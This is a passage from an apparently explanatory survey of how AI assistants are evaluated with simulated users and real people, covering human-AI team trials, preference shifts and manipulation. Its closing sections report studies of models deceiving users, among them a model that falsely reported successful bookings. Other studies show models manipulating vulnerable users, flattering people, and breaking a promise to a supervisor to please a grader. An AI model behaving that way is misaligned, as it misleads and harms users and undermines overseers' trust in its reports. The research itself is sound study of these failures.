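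The errors also go in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31 percent of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with 39 percent. Chance may explain part of this, because the study sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and unusually good or bad results from so few runs tend to be less extreme when the task is repeated.

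A single simulator also hides differences between people. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded with 51 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second.

### Simulators as judges

When simulators fill in the survey, their ratings can also differ from people's. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55 percent of the scale's range, and reported more willingness to use it again. It rated the agent's task completion slightly lower than people did.

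The automatic check also agreed poorly with people. People considered the task successful in 71 percent of the conversations that the program scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it scored 1. Both judgments can be wrong, because customers can't easily see whether the agent changed the right record, and comparing databases doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a failure to help.

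### Better assistants, worse customers

Stronger models were not reliably better simulators. In the GPT family, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. In the Gemini family, it fell from 74.7 for 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much more capable 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be clear, polite and helpful assistants, which makes them unrealistic as customers.

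Asking a model to behave more like a person didn't solve this. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but hedged about twice as often as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the 50 tasks tested.

The newest models in that comparison date from early 2026. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as τ-bench customers and found agent success rates between 82.4 and 84.4 percent, against 63.6 percent with people. The gap appears wider than in the earlier study, but part of the difference may come from a better agent. The agent in *MIMESIS* was GPT-5.5, while the figure for people is identical to the one from the earlier study, and may have been taken from it, where the agent was the older GPT-5.2.

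### Measuring the distance between two crowds

Each simulated customer could be believable while the whole group is far too uniform. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compare the mix of behaviours across thousands of conversations. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. The method has three steps:

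1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorts similar descriptions into 500 groups.
3. A formula compares the share of real conversations in each group, P, with the share of simulated ones, Q.

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

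JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all the groups. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical. Suppose half of real users are terse and half are chatty, while 90 percent of a simulator's users are chatty. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.10. A second simulator whose users are 90 percent terse would have the same divergence, but choosing between the two simulators at random for each conversation would reproduce the real mix exactly.

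Combining simulators helped in practice, though much less than in this example:

| Users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Even the combination was about eight times as far from real coding users as a second group of real users was. Combining similar simulators can increase the divergence, as adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to one of the Gemma models did. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed to reproduce terse and commanding users, and it produced too many greetings, farewells and cheerful thanks.

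The best simulator depends on the task. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, came last of 31 on τ-bench with an index of 46.9, but in the coding conversations it matched real users about as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Playing a τ-bench user such as Mei Davis requires following detailed instructions, which small models do badly. A simulator that passes a test in one setting therefore needs to be tested again before developers use it in another.

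### Rewarding an assistant for what happens later

RLHF usually rewards one answer at a time, which can discourage models from asking useful questions. If someone asks for a program that splits a text file into words, a complete program looks more helpful than a question about punctuation, but it may not treat punctuation the way the user wants.

CollabLLM uses a simulator to look ahead. Its reward for a reply m, given the conversation so far and the user's goal g, is

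reward(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated future, g)

For each possible reply, a simulator with the goal g continues the conversation for a few turns. R then scores the whole conversation by adding a score for completing the task to a language model's rating of how engaging it was, and subtracting a penalty for length.

In the word-splitting example, a rating of immediate helpfulness favoured an assistant that guessed what the user wanted over one that asked. A score for task success alone gave both replies 0, because the guess was wrong and the question had not yet solved anything. Looking two turns ahead clearly favoured the question.

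Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way and had 201 people write documents with either a CollabLLM assistant or an ordinary one. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 percent less time, though some complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 percent for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 28 percent of the clear questions, up from about 10 percent.

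### Does the choice of simulator matter?

The simulator in CollabLLM was an ordinary language model playing a role. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulators while keeping the assistant, the reward and the training method fixed. One was a model playing a role, and the other was the same model after further training on the users' side of real conversations. In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

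| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | People preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (the original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. A developer who tested it only with the simulator used in training would have missed this. Testing with the other simulator revealed the weakness, which suggests that developers could use a different simulator as an inexpensive first check before recruiting people.

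On a separate test built from real conversations, training with a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant, but making the role-playing simulator larger made no significant difference. Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and varied personalities helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator.

Role-playing simulators can still be useful, since CollabLLM improved on its original model with one. The two projects used different assistants and rewards, and Wu and colleagues told their simulator to copy the style of the user's earlier messages.

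Phan and colleagues built an even more difficult simulator, MIMESIS. They trained it on real conversations, people's own reports of why they sent each message, and 13 awkward habits such as hiding what they want, changing the requirements and refusing to clarify. Assistants trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points with nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. No people took part in that final test, so it is only indirect evidence that the assistants serve real users better.

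### Models of people from psychology experiments

Psychology experiments cover a much wider range of choices than conversations, which record what users say in one setting. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The model learned to predict a participant's next choice from a written account of the experiment and their choices so far. It predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment, even for participants it had not seen.

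Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025) pointed out that it could recall strings of 256 digits, while people typically recall about seven. A model can fit the experiments in its training data without having the limits that produced people's answers, so relying on it in new situations is risky.

Most of the tests gave Centaur a real person's earlier choices before each prediction, but a user simulator has to continue from its own. Small errors can therefore build up, as they did for the purely imitative builder in Minecraft. Predicting choices well also doesn't reveal what the person wanted, as the smart pantry showed.

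### Checks before training against a simulator

Training needs a better simulator than testing does. If a simulator accepts broken work one time in ten, a test overrates the agent somewhat. Training with the same simulator would reward the kinds of broken work it accepts, and the agent would learn to produce more of them.

High scores on existing simulator benchmarks do not rule this out. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulators ten faults, such as forgetting the user's requirements, favouring one agent or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. All three missed the favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work than for normal ones.

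The researchers propose checking simulators at three levels: whether a simulator ranks agents as real users would, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Their measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed both the faults and the measures, and they counted a fault as detected if any single measure fell reliably. The group-level measures could not identify the faulty set when only half of the conversations came from simulators that approved broken work. Stopping conversations too early improved scores on some of these measures, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users.

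Taken together, the studies support this sequence of checks:

1. **Replay real cases.** The agent should succeed and fail with the simulator in the same cases as with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) proposes this as a test before developers use a simulator with newer agents. The comparison should cover different groups of users, given the gap between dialects.
2. **Plant faults.** If the developers' measures can't detect a simulator that approves broken work, a good score on them says little.
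3. **Change the simulator.** An assistant that improves only with the simulator it trained with has probably learned that simulator's habits.
4. **Collect new human data during training.** As the assistant changes, it takes conversations to places where the simulator has no real examples to imitate. Hilgard and colleagues went back to real people after each round for the same reason.
5. **Finish with people.** Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area, to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

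## Testing people and AI systems together

A team evaluation scores the result that people reach with an AI system, so the score reflects the errors they miss and the good advice they ignore. Most published benchmarks still test the system alone. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this practice pushes AI development towards replacing people.

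One economic argument for testing people and AI systems together is that developers compete on the scores everyone compares. If those scores measure AI working alone against people working alone, developers have a reason to build systems that replace people, whereas technologies that complement people's skills tend to raise productivity and create new tasks. Benchmarks also mostly reward confident final answers, so developers gain little by building systems that ask good questions, express doubt or help people learn.

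Some effects also appear only when people take part. Tests of whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon already measure what a person and the chatbot can do together, because testing the chatbot alone would underestimate the danger.

The economic argument is the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much new benchmarks would change what companies build, and customers who want to cut staff would still pay for automation.

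They propose three groups of metrics. The examples in the last column apply them to the X-ray system:

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality, time, stability, new solutions | Right diagnoses per hour |
| Human-centred outcomes | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control | Whether the radiologist still reads well without the system |
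| Collaborative fluency | Communication, shared understanding, adapting to the partner, recovery from mistakes | How soon a misread image comes to light |

Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests as the first of three tiers:

1. Standalone benchmarks quickly and cheaply screen for basic capability.
2. Simulated people help developers improve the way a system collaborates.
3. Real participants test systems that are close to deployment, or set a baseline in a new field.

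### Human time as an input

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, had already called for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from the economics of production:

Y = f(K, L)

The function f(K, L) gives the team's performance with a particular model, where K is the model's computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends. Testers would report f(K, L) next to the baselines for the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the person alone, f(0, L). If the team beats both, the result is called complementarity. They would also report how much each extra minute of human time improves the team's performance.

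Suppose a person working alone for 30 minutes scores 65 out of 100, and two AI systems give these results:

| | AI alone | With 10 minutes of human time | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| System B | 60 | 74 | 84 |

A is better for a company that can't spare anyone, and B is better if a person has half an hour. Each of the first ten minutes of the person's time adds 1.4 points with B and 0.2 with A.

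The gain from adding a person is a poor target on its own, because a developer could increase it by making the system worse when it works alone. Rankings should therefore be based on the scores that human-AI teams reach with the same amount of computation and human time.

The Stanford group's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation, but other researchers have run experiments that compare the same baselines.

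### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to assess medical scenarios as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

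The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
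| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3 percent of the time on average. Participants did so about 43 percent of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't.

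The table shows two separate losses. Relevant conditions came up less often in conversation partly because people left out important details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those.

The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. In participants' final answers, 39 percent of the conditions were correct, so people were little better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

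Small differences in wording also mattered. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026) describes two participants who reported the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. The model told the one who described the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital and the one who described a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time. How often the simulated patients succeeded in a scenario was unrelated to how difficult real people found it.

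### Do the results apply to newer models?

The participants used models from 2024. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, OpenAI responded that its current models are much better at answering health questions. Ethan Goh, a doctor at Stanford, pointed out in the same article that people may describe their own symptoms differently from invented ones.

The models already named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, so more medical knowledge alone would not have solved the problem. A newer model could do better by asking more questions or presenting fewer, clearer options. Bean's group plans similar studies in other countries and over time, which could show whether newer models do this.

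*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical LLMs start after somebody has turned a patient's experience into a well-described case. Doctors do much of their work before that point. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

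The format of a test can affect its results even without human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged how urgently patients needed care. It found that the measured failures depended partly on whether the prompts were exam-style or written as a patient might write them.

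A newer experiment, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), recruited 802 adults in the United States, who held 866 conversations with a chatbot in the Google Health app. Some used an assistant that collected information about their problem, helped them list questions for their doctor and wrote a summary. Others used a chatbot built on the same language model but given minimal instructions.

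People benefited more from the structured assistant. Both versions used the same model, so a benchmark score for that model could not have predicted this difference. The study looked at preparation for an appointment, and the researchers left the effects on patients' health to future work.

### The same questions with and without people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

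When GPT-4o and Llama worked alone and could answer freely, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people tried each question themselves first. Chang and colleagues found that people often left out parts of the question, which made the model's task harder. But people also caught some of the model's mistakes, and Llama's users had more to catch because it made more of them.

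Some of the mismatch came from the test format. Standard tests often require the model to reply with a single letter. Scores from this format differed from those of people using the same model by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points.

On individual questions, the model's accuracy alone also matched poorly with people's accuracy when they used it. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. It would have been about 0.9 if people with AI had been as accurate on each question as the model alone. A prediction based on both the model's accuracy and people's unaided accuracy reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

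Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments, most older than today's language models. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, such as classifying images. Results were more favourable in creation tasks, such as writing, but only about a tenth of all the results came from these tasks, so this finding is less certain.

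Combining the two also tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. If this still holds, stronger AI will make complementarity rarer in decision tasks unless people get better at recognising when to follow the AI.

### Trials with better or mixed results

In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without it. The trial tested a complete workflow, in which the AI's risk score helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows an improvement on normal practice but can't establish complementarity.

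Training may also help people use AI well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 medical students. Students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85 percent with the model and zero without it. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention and which suggestions are plausible.

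In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a trial in which 16 experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR's 2026 update pointed towards a real speed-up, but METR considered the new estimate unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI.

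Team tests therefore need to measure time directly. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* makes the same point, noting that both people and AI systems are bad at estimating how long a task takes.

Better models seem to help people on average. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports experiments that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of computation. Each year of model progress reduced the time tasks took by about 8 percent, and a little over half of that reduction came from more computation. A model's capability is therefore a useful guide to the broad trend, even if it poorly predicts the result for a particular team or question.

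### Cost, speed and existing methods

Testing with people costs more than running a benchmark, but payments to participants can be modest. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total for the people in the analysis. Base payments in the main ChatBench study totalled $3,250. Neither total includes platform fees or the researchers' time.

Slowness is a more serious problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the results appeared in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had phased out the model they tested.

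Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing test platforms and recruiting participants online. Running full trials only in the last of their three tiers would also reduce the delay, although Bean's results show how misleading the simulated stage can be.

People also vary more than benchmark questions do, particularly in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring this skill first. Otherwise, a system could score well just because it was paired with more skilled people.

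Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, already has ways to measure trust and mental effort. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these often require surveys, trained observers or people who describe their thoughts aloud, so they don't scale to a public leaderboard with hundreds of systems. Developers could instead estimate trust from records of what users do, but they would first have to check that the estimate is valid, especially if they plan to train a system to raise it.

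This reply is a good argument for new methods on leaderboards and in training. But a hospital that wants to test one system before buying it can use the existing methods, much as Bean and colleagues did.

### When the person delegates and reviews

Team tests are still useful even though agents now complete many long tasks alone. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point with the example of self-driving cars. The cars need thorough standalone tests, but they also share the road with human drivers, and operators monitor the fleets.

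The Stanford formula is another answer, because it doesn't assume that people are useful. If human time adds nothing, f(K, L) will equal f(K, 0), and the test will also show whether people make the result worse.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined delegation to AI agents using 322 simple, well-defined jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, where the researchers work. Expert freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 requirements and checked the agents' work against them. If an agent failed, it could receive the expert's comments and try again.

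| Agent | Completed on first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the expert's comments, because a second attempt without them might also have fixed some of the failures. A fairer test would give all the agents a second attempt, with one group getting expert comments and another getting either no comments or comments from another AI.

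Yi and colleagues also calculate when human help is worth paying for:

minimum job value = extra cost / increase in the chance of success

For example, if feedback costs $15 per job and raises the chance of success by 11.5 percentage points, it pays for itself on jobs worth at least $130. Today's agents are stronger than the ones in the study, so reviewers have fewer failures to fix. This could raise the minimum job value unless reviewing also becomes cheaper.

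Kulveit and colleagues suggest different measures for different kinds of teamwork. If an AI writes a draft for a person to edit, testers should measure how much the edits improve the draft and how easy it is to revise. If a person supervises an AI that makes the decisions, testers should measure how many errors the person catches and whether they stay attentive over time.

A proposed first test would use real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a pair working at the same time, and a pair working at different times. It would record solved problems, code quality, time, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Participants would also solve other problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether they had gained or lost skill.

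For delegated work, the share of jobs that are still wrong after review is roughly

(1 − a) × (1 − d)

where a is the agent's accuracy and d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. The formula leaves out good work that the reviewer spoils. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time and the reviewer catches half of its errors, 1 percent of the jobs are still wrong.

Measuring d is hard with such an accurate agent, because a reviewer would see only about two faulty jobs in a hundred. Testers could plant extra errors, but the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that people may judge work differently when errors are more common. Planting a few errors for each of many reviewers would be safer.

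The test should also count all the time people spend, including writing the request and redoing failed work. It should check the result against what the person wanted as well as what they wrote, since an agent can meet every written requirement and still produce something the person can't use.

### Effects on the people themselves

A person can follow good advice or finish a task without being better off in the long run. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, studied what happened after 2,302 people asked a chatbot for personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that most participants said they followed advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but that the conversations brought no lasting gain in wellbeing.

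*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also found different short-term and long-term effects in a month-long experiment. People felt slightly better during conversations with an AI that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided it. The benefit faded with repeated use, and their wellbeing did not improve over the month.

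Systems designed to improve wellbeing may do a little better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an app called Flourish. Users became calmer and avoided the control group's decline in wellbeing, but both effects were very small.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to assess such effects before a system reaches the public. ImpactBench has 809 metrics, each describing something an assistant should or shouldn't do. For example, helping a student reason towards an answer counts as good, while doing the student's work for them counts as harmful.

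A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the assistant. Another language model then judges whether the assistant showed the good behaviour or avoided the harmful one. The test covered 48,540 conversations with ten leading models, six per metric for each model. The tested models showed the good behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 percent. The simulated users put pressure on the assistants, so the second figure doesn't mean that assistants cause harm in nearly half of ordinary conversations.

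Most of the experts agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge 83.3 percent of the time on the conversations they reviewed. That supports the judge's ratings of the transcripts. But the conversations include no real users, so the scores describe how assistants behave without showing whether that behaviour affects people as expected. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to assistants with high or low scores, then measuring their learning, loneliness or anxiety several weeks later.

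## Manipulation, changing preferences and the case against modelling people

A deployed system can change the behaviour it learned to predict, and then learn from the changed behaviour. Researchers call this performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that name by Perdomo and colleagues.

Suppose a clinic predicts what share of patients will miss their appointments and overbooks to match. Overbooking makes waits longer, which keeps more patients away. In this invented example, 10 percent of patients miss their appointments when the clinic doesn't overbook, and every percentage point in the prediction adds half a point:

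actual rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted rate

The clinic first predicts the old rate, then retrains each year on the latest records.

| Year | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

At 20 percent, the prediction is exactly right and retraining changes nothing. This is a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it helps to produce. It is a poor result for the clinic, because twice as many patients stay away as before. The forecasts would also be more accurate if the clinic always predicted zero and never overbooked. Their average squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point. Retraining can't find this better option, because each round treats the latest records as fixed.

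People may also act to change what a model predicts about them, which researchers call strategic behaviour. If a clinic gives the best appointment times to patients who seem likely to turn up, and confirming by text raises a patient's predicted chance of attending, everyone has a reason to confirm. Confirmations then stop predicting who will come.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that a language model's earlier answers may affect how raters judge later ones.

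### Which version of the person counts?

If a system can change what a person wants, "maximise the user's reward" no longer describes a single goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. The assistant could follow her earlier wishes or her present ones. It could also soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food, which would leave her fully satisfied.

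The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to moving from situation s to situation s′ through action a. The cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The goal is ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best under every θ the person could reach.

In another example, a system can either repeatedly show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values seeing them at −100. Once he believes them, he values seeing them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing them three times is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

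Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite problem. He longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Carroll and colleagues use such cases to test eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so even one step of influence pays |
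| Initial reward | The person at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence on how they change | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Myopic | The person at the next step only | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
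| Privileged | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and Derek's problem remains |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could reach, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Current methods loosely resemble the first three. Recommender systems add up clicks as they happen, and RLHF raters judge an answer after reading it. Developers who fit a reward model once and then optimise against it for a long time come closer to the third. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the system, like the clinic, has reached a stable point.

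Better data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, which remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how its actions change the person. The mathematics doesn't resolve it either, because Bob's numbers could equally describe a good teacher helping a reluctant pupil come to love difficult books, which most people would welcome. The last objective is too cautious as a general rule, but it is useful as a warning. If no action is acceptable to every version of the person, developers have to decide which influence is legitimate, or whether to build the system at all.

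### Training on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would lead it to influence the people who gave them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2 percent of users rewarded such support, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while still giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice.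 This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. The researchers also used a second model to discard harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false booking reports, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling.

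All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues describe some of the set-ups as unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had a milder problem with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that several changes had contributed to this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had liked the model, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it within days. It reported no evidence that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

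In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that this would reduce some kinds of influence and make others worse. Clickbait loses users' trust over time, so training a system for long-term satisfaction discourages it. But such training also rewards influence that works slowly, as with Bob.

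In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got higher approval than average. But approval was below average where users seemed to have acted on distorted values or taken actions that weren't really their own. Ratings given straight away may therefore miss later regret.

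Feedback may not be the main source of flattery, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people had only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The preference also depended on who gave the ratings. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In a dataset that sampled raters across five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by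 2 points.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, instead of what its developers or users want. The two usually coincide during training, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

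They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The method works like this:

1. Write a large set of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer, but never how AI models behave.
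4. Give both copies a programming task in which they have to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but need the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew during training. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it was not simply less honest.

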